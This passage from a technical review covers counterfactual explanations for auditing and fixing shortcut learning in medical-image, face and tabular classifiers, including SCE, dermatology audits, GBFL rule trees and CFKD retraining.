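The team's second test used tissue patches from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides from several hospitals. In their sample, every malignant patch came from one hospital and every benign patch from another, so any difference between the hospitals' slides, such as the shade of the stain, would predict the diagnosis perfectly. To measure what a counterfactual had changed, they trained a separate network on the full collection, where the hospital doesn't predict the diagnosis, and used it to score each patch for hospital and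 diagnosis.

The "shortcut score" in the table is again the rate at which counterfactuals changed the network's dominant feature, relative to how often it was dominant. The score covers only successful flips and can slightly exceed 100%. Bender and colleagues do not name the dominant feature for the slides, but it is presumably the hospital.

| Explainer | Squares: flipped | Squares: shortcut score | Slides: flipped | Slides: shortcut score |
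|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 36.7% | 56.5% | 12.8% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 0% | 93.0% | 2.1% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 7.4% | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| SCE | 100% | 103.9% | 53.0% | 64.8% |

Only SCE, the team's own method, reliably revealed the background in the squares. On the slides, SCE and FastDiME did equally well, while ACE and DiME mostly failed to reveal the shortcut. DiME flipped the most slides but revealed the shortcut least often, so choosing an explainer by its flip rate would have meant picking the worst one for detecting the shortcut.

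SCE's advantage on the slides is that its flips were less likely to be adversarial. All of them also flipped the prediction of a retrained copy of the network, compared with 60% of FastDiME's, 45% of DiME's and 29% of ACE's.

Bender and colleagues also switched off parts of SCE to see which mattered for the squares. Without its smoothed copy of the classifier, SCE flipped only 2% of the images, because the network's output barely changes over large regions and a search that follows the slope gets stuck there. Removing SCE's preference for changing few pixels lowered the shortcut score from 103.9% to 25.8%. Such a preference might be expected to steer a search away from the large background and towards the small square, but this result shows that it can't be the whole reason the other methods missed the background.

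They then retrained the networks with a simulated user who knew the right answers and corrected the counterfactuals' labels. With SCE, retraining removed 93.4% of the errors on unbiased squares but only 22.0% on unbiased slides. With DiME, the slide network got slightly worse.

### Five skin-cancer classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audits five classifiers in which no one had planted a bias. The journal version is titled *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The classifiers distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two of them, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, came from smartphone apps, and two, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, from academic research. The team built the fifth,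 SIIM-ISIC, as a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition.

They trained two generators for each classifier, one on ordinary photographs and one on dermoscopic images, which dermatologists take through a magnifier that shows deeper layers of the skin. Each generator produced two versions of a lesion picture, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant.

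Two board-certified dermatologists first rejected pictures with visible artefacts. They then independently examined pairs made from 192 lesions, one pair per lesion for each classifier, without knowing which version was the malignant one or which classifier was involved. For each pair, they chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and recorded what differed. For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The team turned these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add to it. Unlike CEM-MAF and CCE, the audit could therefore include any difference that a dermatologist noticed and could describe.

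| Difference within a pair | Which way it pushed the classifiers | Medical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sound |
| Atypical pigment network | Malignant, for three classifiers | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Sound |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Sound |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depended on the classifier | Debatable |
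| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in photographs | Debatable |
| More visible skin grooves | Benign, for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Debatable |
| Pinker image | Depended on the classifier | Almost certainly unsound |
| Darker surrounding skin, in photographs | Malignant | A risk for patients with dark skin |

The debatable features can carry some relevant information. Brown spots can reflect age or sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, and hair may indicate where on the body the lesion is. But no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma uses the spots, and the team found no literature showing that dermatologists commonly use any of these features of the surrounding skin.

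In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the audit's senior researchers, suggests that hair could become a spurious feature if a training set contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That would fit the photographs in which hair pushed a classifier towards "malignant". In dermoscopic images, hair usually had the opposite effect, which would require a training set with many harmless moles on hairy skin. Counting how often hair appears in the malignant and benign training images would test both explanations, at least for the classifiers whose training data are public.

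Scanoma agreed most often with the dermatologists about which picture in each pair looked more malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate. ModelDerm disagreed with them more often than expected by chance on dermoscopic images, which it had never been trained on. Comparing classifiers with experts can therefore reveal when a classifier associates a feature with the wrong diagnosis, but it does not identify the most accurate classifier.

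How often the dermatologists noted a feature is also a poor measure of its effect on a classifier. They noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its dermoscopic pairs. To test the effect directly, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula and recorded each classifier's output. DeepDerm's output changed the most, falling by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. As in the counterfactuals, making images pinker shifted DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant. Lighting or a camera's colour settings could produce the same colour shift in everyday use.

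### When the generator changes two things at once

DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the darker skin in their pictures represented skin tone or poor lighting, because a generator can learn the two as a single change. The same objection applies to every audit in this section. If two features occur together in the generator's training data, the generator may change both when it is meant to change only one, and the classifier may be responding to the other.

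A simplified classifier makes the problem exact. Suppose that its score adds up evidence from the view $v$ and the visible fluid $e$, with weights $a$ and $b$. If the generator changes the view by $\Delta v$ and accidentally changes the fluid by $r$, the score changes by

$$\Delta s=a\,\Delta v+b\,r$$

Even a classifier that ignores the view ($a=0$) can change its output, and an auditor would then wrongly conclude that it uses the view.

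Such accidents are common. Xing and colleagues used separate classifiers to check what their generators had altered. When used to change only the view, a hierarchical VAE, an older type of generator, also changed the patient's apparent sex in 27% of the images, compared with 5% for RadCF. SDXL, a general text-to-image model, was supposed to change only the effusion but altered the view in 25% of the images and the sex in 32%.

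RadCF may accidentally change the fluid when it changes the view. After a change of view, the effusion check still matched the original label in 72.6% of the images, compared with 82.7% after a change of age and 80.7% after a change of sex. Some of these mismatches are errors in the check, which is far from perfect on real X-rays. The check also uses separate classifiers for AP and PA images, so changing the view changes the classifier too. The figures therefore don't establish how much the fluid changed, if at all.

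The main protection in the X-ray audit is that it used one generator to test all ten bias levels, much as Feghahati and colleagues used one generator for four digit networks. The accidental change $r$ should then be about the same throughout, so only $a$ and $b$ can explain why the rate rose from 11% to 47%. A classifier that learns to rely on the view has less need for the fluid, so $b$ should fall as the bias grows, if it changes at all, which leaves $a$ as the explanation. The planted link was also the reverse of the usual one, in which AP patients tend to have more fluid. If RadCF had learned the usual link, turning an AP image into a PA image would have removed fluid, while the biased classifiers took PA as a sign of fluid. The two effects would have partly cancelled, making the shortcut look weaker.

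That argument depends on comparing classifiers with known amounts of bias. Someone auditing one hospital's classifier gets a single rate, say 30%, and cannot tell how much of it comes from $r$.

The mirrored and recoloured control images don't help with this because they weren't made by the generator. Even at the lowest bias level, the classifiers' AUC dropped from 0.841 on real images to 0.748 on counterfactuals, so something in the generated images made effusion harder to detect. A better control would be to regenerate each X-ray with its view unchanged and compare the classifier's predictions on that image and on the counterfactual, as Reber and colleagues did for text by rewriting it twice. Xing and colleagues regenerated images in this way to measure how well RadCF preserves a patient's anatomy, but they do not report the effusion classifiers' predictions on them.

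A generator can also change too little. The noise $u$ should contain no information about the view, but a linear classifier could still predict the view from it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.967 for the one version of RadCF that the team tested. If the counterfactual keeps some of the old view, the audit will underestimate how much the classifier relies on the view.

In the dermatology audit, both pictures in a pair came from the generator, so any artefact they share cancels out. The X-ray audit lacks this control. DeGrave and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the method they had adapted. During training, a second network checks whether the generated pictures look real. The original version compared a "malignant" picture only with real pictures that the classifier had labelled malignant, which rewarded the generator for copying anything typical of them, whether or not the classifier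 used it. The revised version compares each picture with real pictures of every kind. The team also retrained a generator from scratch and found that the same features differed within pairs, so the result was not a quirk of one training run. But a second generator trained on the same photographs would learn the same correlations, so none of these controls separates skin tone from lighting.

The hardest case is when the generator and the classifier learn from the same biased images. The X-ray study avoided this by training RadCF on 100,000 images from the full NIH collection instead of the biased samples of about 5,000. The 0.95 sample contained just 31 AP images with effusion, too few for a generator to learn what fluid looks like in that view. The problem could be worse with the tissue slides. Bender and colleagues do not specify whether they trained their generator on the biased sample.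 If they did, its training data included no malignant tissue from the second hospital, so it could not learn that hospital and diagnosis are separate.

The solution is to change the suspected feature without a learned generator, as DeGrave and colleagues did with colour. They could do this only for colour because no existing tool could reliably add, for example, an atypical pigment network without changing anything else. Sometimes the change can be made before the picture is taken. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, describes an earlier study of a skin-cancer classifier approved for use in Europe. The investigators suspected that the classifier was reacting to the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin, so they put the ink on patients' skin and compared the classifier's output before and after.

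## Turning explanations of single decisions into a readable model

Putting ink on a patient's skin tests one suspicion about a classifier, but a bank that has to account for every loan decision may want to read the whole decision procedure. The usual way to get a readable version of a network is distillation, which trains a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to give the network's answers. But a tree can give the network's answer for an applicant and still be wrong about what would have changed that answer. Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent this in *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* by building the tree from pertinent positives (PPs) and pertinent negatives (PNs).

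Global Boolean feature learning (GBFL) turns each explanation into a Boolean feature, a condition that is either true or false, and builds a tree from these features that covers all the data. The explanations come from the version of CEM for tables, which measures the values in each column relative to a base value such as the median.

### From a rejected loan to a rule

In their example, a network rejects a loan applicant who is 27, owes 30,000 and earns 50,000. With a debt of 20,000 and everything else unchanged, the network would still reject the applicant, so that profile is a PP. With a salary of 70,000, it would approve the loan, so that profile is a PN.

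The PP gives a lower bound on debt, because a debt of 20,000 was enough for a rejection and a larger one presumably would be too. The PN gives an upper bound on salary, because the rejection holds only while the salary stays below 70,000. Together they give the rule "debt above 20,000 and salary below 70,000".

For columns where the applicant is below the base value, the inequalities point the other way. Write $p_j$, $n_j$ and $b_j$ for the values of column $j$ in the PP, the PN and the base. A new applicant $z$ satisfies the rule if this product is 1:

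$$\prod_{p_j>b_j}\mathbf 1(z_j>p_j)\prod_{p_j<b_j}\mathbf 1(z_j<p_j)\prod_{n_j>b_j}\mathbf 1(z_j<n_j)\prod_{n_j<b_j}\mathbf 1(z_j>n_j)$$

Each $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The last two products should cover only the columns that the PN changed. (The printed formula omits this restriction. Without it, the rule would require a debt below 30,000, and the applicant who gave rise to the rule would fail it.)

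These bounds are too loose, since a debt of 20 million also satisfies the rule. Their exact values are also so specific that hardly any two applicants would produce the same rule. Pedapati and colleagues therefore round each bound to a grid of 10 to 30 values per column. They also add a bound on the far side of the applicant's own value, $\Delta$ grid points beyond the nearest one. The table shows the example with $\Delta=1$. The base values and grids are invented because the paper gives none for this example.

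| | Base | Applicant | PP | PN | Nearby grid points | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt (thousands) | 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 12, 18, 25, 35, 50 | at least 18, below 50 |
| Age | 40 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 18, 24, 30, 36 | at least 18, below 30 |
| Salary (thousands) | 40 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 35, 45, 55, 65, 80 | at least 45, below 65 |

For debt, the grid point just below the PP's 20,000 is 18,000. The grid point just above the applicant's 30,000 is 35,000, and $\Delta=1$ moves the upper limit one point further, to 50,000. Age gets conditions even though neither explanation changed it, because the PP left it at 27, which differs from the base value of 40.

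The finished rule covers combinations that neither explanation tested. Suppose the network approves anyone whose salary exceeds their debt by at least 40,000, which is consistent with its decisions on the applicant, the PP and the PN. Someone aged 27 with a debt of 20,000 and a salary of 62,000 satisfies the rule for rejection, yet the network approves them. The PP was tested only at the applicant's original salary and the PN only at the original debt, so the rule is a guess where both salary and debt are favourable.

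### A tree whose branches are rules

GBFL produces a rule of this kind for every training point and merges identical ones. It then makes a new table with one row per training point and one column per rule, and enters 1 wherever the point satisfies the rule. A standard program grows a decision tree of height five or less on this table. Each branch checks a whole rule, whereas an ordinary tree would compare a single column with a threshold. Somebody who satisfies the loan rule might be classified as "reject", and everybody else would move on to the next rule.

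Pedapati and colleagues do not specify whether the tree learns from the true labels or from the network's predictions. If it learns from the true labels, only the rules would carry information about the network. They also stress that the rules come from the explanations alone, not the original data, but filling in the new table requires every original row.

The number of rules could be a problem too. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Learning Global Transparent Models consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020), one reviewer asks how many rules there are and suspects there could be as many as a significant fraction of the number of data points. The largest table in the study has 480,559 rows, about 360,000 of them for training. If no two rules were the same, the new table would have 130 billion cells.

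### The consistency score

To measure whether a tree $T$ follows the network $h$ around each point as well as at it, Pedapati and colleagues define

$$C=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf 1\big[\,T(x)=h(x),\;\;T(p(x))=h(x),\;\;T(n(x))\neq h(x)\,\big]$$

where $p(x)$ and $n(x)$ are the PP and PN of point $x$, and $D$ is the set of points. A point counts only if the tree agrees with the network about the point itself, keeps that class for the PP and leaves it for the PN. For the loan applicant, the tree has to reject the original profile and the one with less debt, and approve the one with the higher salary.

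A tree that always gives the same answer scores zero, since it never changes class on a PN. With two classes, a tree that guessed independently on all three profiles would score $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12$, or 12.5%. With three classes, the same guessing would score 7.4%, but the score is also more lenient because it accepts any class other than the original for the PN. One reviewer points out that the tree should have to give the network's class. If the original object is a galaxy and the network classifies the PN as a quasar, a tree that predicts "star" still gets credit.

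The same reviewer calls the test circular, because the PPs and PNs define the score and also supply the rules. The objection is reasonable, but one of the comparisons weakens it. Pedapati and colleagues also trained a tree on the original data with all the PPs and PNs added as extra rows, which they call augmentation. That tree was trained on the same explanations and usually scored worst, so having the explanations does not guarantee a good score. The score still cannot show whether a tree would match a different PP of the same size, and another reviewer lists relying on a single PP and PN per point as a weakness.

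### Six tables of data

The study used six public data tables. The other two methods compared were a plain tree, trained on the original columns and true labels, and ordinary distillation, which trains a tree on the original columns and the network's outputs. All figures are percentages.

| Data | Consistency: plain | Distillation | Augmentation | GBFL | Accuracy: plain | GBFL | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
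| Breast cancer | 18.8 | 22.5 | 5.9 | 50.1 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Sky survey | 31.1 | 33.6 | 3.9 | 48.8 | 99.2 | 97.7 | 99.7 |
| Waveforms | 12.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 75.9 | 75.5 | 85.8 |
| Credit cards | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 60.7 | 59.9 | 69.4 |
| Diabetes (no PNs) | 62.0 | 64.6 | 58.9 | 68.8 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 83.0 |
| Magic (no PNs) | 54.0 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 56.8 | 79.2 | 77.3 | 89.0 |

The best result is on breast cancer, where consistency rises from 18.8% to 50.1% with no loss of accuracy compared with the plain tree, and the GBFL tree is 3.1 points less accurate than the network. The gain on the sky survey is also substantial. On the other four tables, the GBFL tree is 8 to 12 points less accurate than the network. A plain tree is about as far behind on each of them, so most of that loss comes from using a small tree at all.

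The margin over distillation is harder to trust, because the distilled trees were suspiciously inaccurate. On the waveforms, the tree trained on the network's answers was 61.2% accurate, compared with 75.9% for the plain tree, which was trained on the true labels. On the credit cards, the distilled tree was 48.6% accurate. Training on the answers of a network that is right 86% of the time should not lower a tree's accuracy this much, so the plain tree seems the safer baseline.

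The search found no PNs on Diabetes or Magic, an astronomy dataset. Pedapati and colleagues therefore dropped the third condition for both, which is why these two rows have the highest scores in the table. With only two conditions left, guessing would score 25%. The gain over the plain tree is less than seven points on Diabetes and less than three on Magic, where augmentation did slightly better. Without PNs, the score also loses its intended advantage over plain accuracy, which was to measure what would change a decision.

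Even where the search did find PNs, it may have found few. All the credit card scores that involve PNs, for all four methods, are multiples of 1/199. The 7.0% is 14 customers out of 199, and the 3.5% is 7. The scores for the sky survey and the waveforms also fit totals of 518 and 583, respectively. The team kept a quarter of each table for testing, which would be 7,500 rows for the credit card data, 2,500 for the sky survey and 1,250 for the waveforms. The paper does not mention the smaller totals, but a natural explanation is that the remaining rows had no PN.

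### What 7% means for an auditor

Suppose an auditor at the credit card company uses the tree to explain why the network classified a customer as likely to default. For 93 customers in 100, the tree disagrees with the network about the customer, the part of their profile that was enough for the decision, or the change that would have reversed it. The tree agrees on all three for the other 7%, which is double the plain tree's score but below the 12.5% that guessing would achieve, so an auditor should not use this tree to explain any individual decision.

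Pedapati and colleagues also report the PN condition separately, and the result on the credit card data is much better, with 149 of the 199 customers (74.9%) meeting it. They take such figures as evidence that GBFL is especially faithful to PNs. However, a tree can satisfy this condition by being wrong about the customer. If the network predicts "default" and the tree predicts "no default" for the customer and everyone like them, then the tree also predicts "no default" for the PN and meets the condition without changing its prediction. This probably happened often, since only 14 of the 149 also met the other two conditions.

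The network may not have been accurate enough to be worth copying. *CEL*, a library and benchmark of counterfactual methods (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), lists a credit default table that also has 30,000 rows, with 77.9% of customers in one class. If the proportions were the same here, always predicting that class would have beaten the network's 69.4% accuracy. The team that trained the network may have rebalanced the data first, but their paper does not mention it.

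### Sorting the sky by plate number

The sky survey shows what a reader might gain from the rules. The task is to classify an object as a star, a galaxy or a quasar (a bright galactic centre powered by a black hole). The data match Baselight's *Sloan Digital Sky Survey DR14*, a public table of 10,000 objects with 17 columns besides the class. Pedapati and colleagues print the tree's four most important rules, each with bounds on the same nine columns. These are five of the nine:

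| Rule | Plate number | Fibre number | Date of observation | Right ascension (degrees) | Redshift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,771 | 419–629 | 42,354–57,481 | 137–233 | 0–0.80 |
| 2 | 443–2,213 | 52–262 | 42,354–57,481 | 110–165 | 0–0.80 |
| 3 | 0–1,771 | 157–524 | 42,354–57,481 | 233–261 | 0–0.80 |
| 4 | 0–1,771 | 367–577 | 42,354–57,481 | 233–261 | 0–0.80 |

Redshift, the stretching of an object's light as it recedes, is a proper feature because distant galaxies and quasars have much higher redshifts than nearby stars. Right ascension describes an object's position in the sky. The first three columns describe the observing equipment and schedule. According to the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS) glossary, a plate is a metal disc with a hole drilled for each object that astronomers want to observe. An optical fibre in each hole carries the light to the instrument. The date is a running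 count of days.

None of these is a property of a star, but the plate number can still help to predict the class, because the astronomers designed each plate for a particular programme. In SDSS's *Special plates*, most of the plates of SEGUE, a survey of stars in the Milky Way, have numbers between 1880 and 2714. Rules 1, 3 and 4 exclude all of these plates. SDSS's *Optical Spectra* lists plates 7334, 7336 and 7337 under a quasar programme. The fibre number can help in the same way, and all four rules require one below 640. The original instrument had 640 fibres and its successor 1,000, so a number above 640 can only come from the later surveys, which mainly targeted galaxies and quasars.

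Pedapati and colleagues do not discuss any of this, and the idea that their rules expose a dataset bias is an inference from the survey's documentation. If this is correct, the network's classifications depend partly on what the astronomers expected to find when they drilled the plate. The network would then do worse on another telescope's data, where the plate numbers mean something else or don't exist.

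A column can have the same bounds in several rules without being important. Pedapati and colleagues suggest that redshift, date and declination (the other sky coordinate) are probably the most important columns, because their bounds do not change across several rules. But the date condition is the same in every rule because it has no effect. Apache Point Observatory's *SDSS 2.5M Observing Log* (2005) gives 25 November 2005 as day 53,700, so the lower bound, day 42,354, falls in 1974. The survey began in 2000, so this bound excludes nothing. The upper bound falls in 2016 and is probably the last date in the table.

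The odd date seems to come from the grid. The printed bounds look as if the program had cut each range into 19 equal steps starting from zero, since the lower date is 14/19 of the upper one and every fibre bound is a multiple of 52.42. The paper instead says that the grid points divide each column into intervals with equal shares of the data, which would not explain a grid point in 1974.

The plate and fibre bounds do exclude real objects, so those columns remain suspect, but a column can also appear in a rule merely because the PP left it away from its base value. Changing only the plate number for many objects and counting how often the predicted class changes would show whether the network uses it. Retraining without the column would show whether it is needed. *Classifying celestial objects with ML*, Canever's personal project on the same data release, dropped the plate, fibre and date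 columns as identifiers or irrelevant, and its classifier still scored 0.99 on test data. Removing them from Pedapati and colleagues' network would probably have had little effect on its accuracy.

### Thirty conditions in one rule

An auditor has to read the rules to notice any of this. Pedapati and colleagues call the model "reasonably easy to parse", but one NeurIPS reviewer disagrees. A sky survey rule sets a lower and an upper bound on nine columns, which makes 18 comparisons, so a decision that passes through five rules can involve 90 comparisons. The plain trees never reached a height of five, so they need at most four comparisons per decision. Another reviewer's main concern was that the paper compares the trees' heights but not their complexity, and the reviewer later noted that the authors' reply had not addressed this.

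The breast cancer rules are even longer. The most important one has conditions on 30 measurements of cell nuclei, so the table's best result comes from some of its least readable rules. If a new patient doesn't match such a rule, the reader learns only that at least one of about 30 conditions was not met.

Long rules also require long explanations, because a PP and a PN with $k$ columns each can produce a rule with at most $2k$ columns. A rule with 30 columns therefore needs a PP and a PN that average at least 15. The method for finding these explanations penalises the number of columns but does not cap it. Artelt and Hammer's PPs for breast cancer data used only one feature each, though they explained a much simpler classifier.

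Some conditions could simply be removed. The first breast cancer rule requires one of the smoothness measurements to be at least 0, which is always true. Three of the six conditions in a Magic rule require a length, a width and an angle not to be negative, and removing them leaves a readable rule with three conditions. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for an attempt to drop conditions while keeping most of the accuracy and consistency, and thought this would substantially benefit the paper. In its summary of the discussion, NeurIPS praised the idea and the evaluation but asked for a clearer statement that the method suits only tabular data and models without long combinations of conditions.

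### Summarising many counterfactuals

Later researchers mostly stopped trying to reproduce the whole classifier and summarised only what would change its decisions. Their narrower, practical aim was to tell rejected applicants, individually or as a group, how to get accepted. This is still a small field, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that global counterfactuals have received far less attention than explanations of single decisions.

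AReS, an early method from the same year as GBFL, uses rules that each recommend the same change for everyone they cover. *GLOBE-CE* (2023) fixes only the direction of the change and lets its size vary, so one applicant might need 5,000 more in salary and another 20,000. This makes it possible to compare groups. If women need a change twice as large as men do in the same direction, the classifier or its training data is worth checking for bias.

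Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, reverse GBFL's order. Their method, T-CREx, starts with a tree or a set of trees trained to imitate the classifier and derives the explanations of single decisions from it. Every node of a tree corresponds to a box, a set of ranges such as "salary above 65,000 and debt below 20,000". T-CREx keeps the largest boxes in which the classifier gives the desired answer for, say, at least 90% of the real data points, provided that the box contains a minimum share of the data. For an applicant $x$ and a box $R$, it computes

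$$\text{cost}(x,R)=\text{changes}(x,R)-\text{feasibility}(R)$$

where the first term is the number of columns that $x$ would have to change to get into the box, and the second is the share of the data inside it. That share is at most 1, so the number of changes nearly always decides, and the more populated box wins a tie. The method then describes, again with ranges, which applicants each box is cheapest for. Bewley and colleagues call these descriptions metarules. In their two-column example, people with low values in both columns go to a small box that they can reach by changing one column, and everyone else goes to a larger one.

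These rules have two advantages over GBFL's. Each has a known accuracy on real data, so the loan rule's untested corner would lower its measured accuracy if real applicants fell there. Readers can also see whom each rule is for, whereas the printed sky survey rules omit the class they predict. Bewley and colleagues report that T-CREx matches or beats earlier rule-based methods on various measures and runs orders of magnitude faster, although its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of columns.

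*GLANCE* (2024) looks for a handful of changes that together reverse unfavourable decisions for nearly everyone. Such a short list is far easier to read than a tree of 18-part rules. With eight changes, one version reversed between 94.6% and 99.9% of the unfavourable decisions on five public datasets covering credit, income and criminal justice.

However, a change can reverse the decision for nearly everyone just because it is large. On HELOC, a table of home credit applications, the version that reversed 96.4% of decisions used changes with an average size of 24.9, while another version reversed 79.6% with an average size of 8.0. Advice to clear all debts and double one's income would reverse most rejections by most banks, but it would reveal very little about any particular bank's classifier. An investigator looking for bias therefore needs small changes, even if each works for fewer people.

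Furman and colleagues put AReS, GLOBE-CE, GLANCE and T-CREx into one benchmark because earlier studies had used different data splits, classifiers and measures, which made them hard to compare. The benchmark measures how often the changes work, how large they are, how many columns they involve and how realistic the results look. Unlike these measures, GBFL's score also covers whether a summary agrees with the classifier about cases whose decision should stay the same. One could compute it for T-CREx by checking that an applicant and their PP lie outside every box for the opposite decision, and that their PN lies inside one.

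## Using contrastive explanations to retrain a biased classifier

A decision tree distilled from a biased classifier may make the bias readable, but the bias remains in the classifier. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), introduced in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023), is meant to remove the bias by retraining the classifier on its own counterfactuals. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.) Here, "distillation" means that a teacher (a person or model that the researchers trust) passes its judgement on to the classifier, called the student.

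A program takes a training image and generates a counterfactual that the student puts in another class. The teacher compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the counterfactual is added to the training data with the original label. After the program has gone through the training images, the researchers retrain the student and can repeat the process with new counterfactuals.

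### One round on a smile classifier

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) added a watermark to every face in a sample from CelebA. The watermark was bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others, so the 800 training images included only 8 unsmiling faces with a bold watermark and 8 smiling faces with a faint one. The student learned to classify faces by the watermark. It was 51.3% accurate, about the same as guessing, on test images with equal numbers of all four combinations of expression and watermark, and 7.3% accurate on the worst combination.

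Two of their counterfactuals start from an unsmiling face and change the student's answer to "smiling". In one, the mouth now smiles, which makes it a true counterfactual because the true class has changed too. In the other, the mouth is the same but the watermark is bolder. This false counterfactual goes into the training data labelled "not smiling", which adds an example of a rare combination.

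Suppose that one round produces 300 false counterfactuals from each class (an invented number).

| Training images | Faint watermark | Bold watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Not smiling | 392 | 8, then 308 |
| Smiling | 8, then 308 | 392 |

The rule "bold means smiling" is right for 98% of the training images before the round and 56% afterwards, so the student has to learn a better rule.

The 2023 version also added the true counterfactuals, with their new label. Delzer and Bender discard them, arguing that they mostly fall into the common combinations. That is correct if the watermark changed along with the mouth. But if only the mouth changed on a face with a faint watermark, the result is a smiling face with a faint watermark, which is also rare. The later version may therefore discard useful images.

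CFKD uses feedback accuracy to decide when to stop retraining. This is the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as true. Ordinary validation accuracy cannot show when to stop, because the validation images usually have the same bias as the training images. In one of the 2023 experiments, feedback accuracy rose with accuracy on unbiased images, while validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction.

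### Follicles, hair and tissue

The idea came from a toxicology task, counting follicles in rat ovaries. A follicle counts as "growing" rather than "primordial" if it has additional layers of granulosa cells. LRP heatmaps suggested that the classifier was not using these layers, but did not show what it used instead. Counterfactuals showed that it used size, because they made the follicles larger or smaller. After three rounds of retraining, each with 100 counterfactuals that the researchers judged themselves, the counterfactuals removed granulosa cells instead. The researchers had no unbiased follicle images, so they could not measure the improvement in accuracy.

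The researchers tested CFKD on hair-colour classifiers trained on three biased versions of CelebA, in which blond hair went with a watermark, a change in brightness or a colour tint. At the strongest bias, the training data contained no counterexamples, and accuracy on balanced test images fell as low as 50%. Up to 12 rounds of CFKD, with 500 counterfactuals each, brought accuracy closer to the 91% of the teacher, a network trained on unbiased images. CFKD also improved a classifier of colorectal tissue that had learned to rely on stain strength.

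The 2023 paper shows most of these gains only in charts. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a later version that generates its counterfactuals with the explainer SCE. The smile classifier improved from 51.3% to 79.6% with SCE, and to 79.4% with another explainer, ACE. But ACE brought no improvement on the synthetic squares or the Camelyon17 tissue slides, so the loop's success depends heavily on the explainer.

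### Five corrections compared

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways of correcting the same students. All four need group labels, which record both an image's class and whether it has the spurious feature. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with large errors. The other two compute a concept vector for the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes the vector's direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.

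The spurious features were the background of the squares, the watermark for smiles, sex for hair colour, the hospital for Camelyon17 and size for the follicles. Every dataset except the follicles had a symmetric version, with two rare groups, and an asymmetric version, with one. Each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images, whereas the smallest follicle group had 93 training images.

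The table gives the average of the accuracies on the four groups, in per cent.

| Data | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiles, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiles, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
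| Hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Slides, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Slides, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine rows and second on two. Its mean over all nine is 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC and 64.7% without correction. None of the test images came from the generator, so these gains are better evidence than those in the chest X-ray experiment, where retraining on counterfactuals barely helped on real images.

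CFKD's lead is smaller on each classifier's worst group, and performance on that group matters more if the rare group consists of patients. By that measure, CFKD came first on only four of the nine. On the symmetric slides, it scored 45.9% on its worst group, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC.

### What did not reproduce

CFKD failed on the asymmetric slides. Average accuracy did not change, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause. The counterfactuals looked plausible to them, but they point out that judging such images takes expert knowledge.

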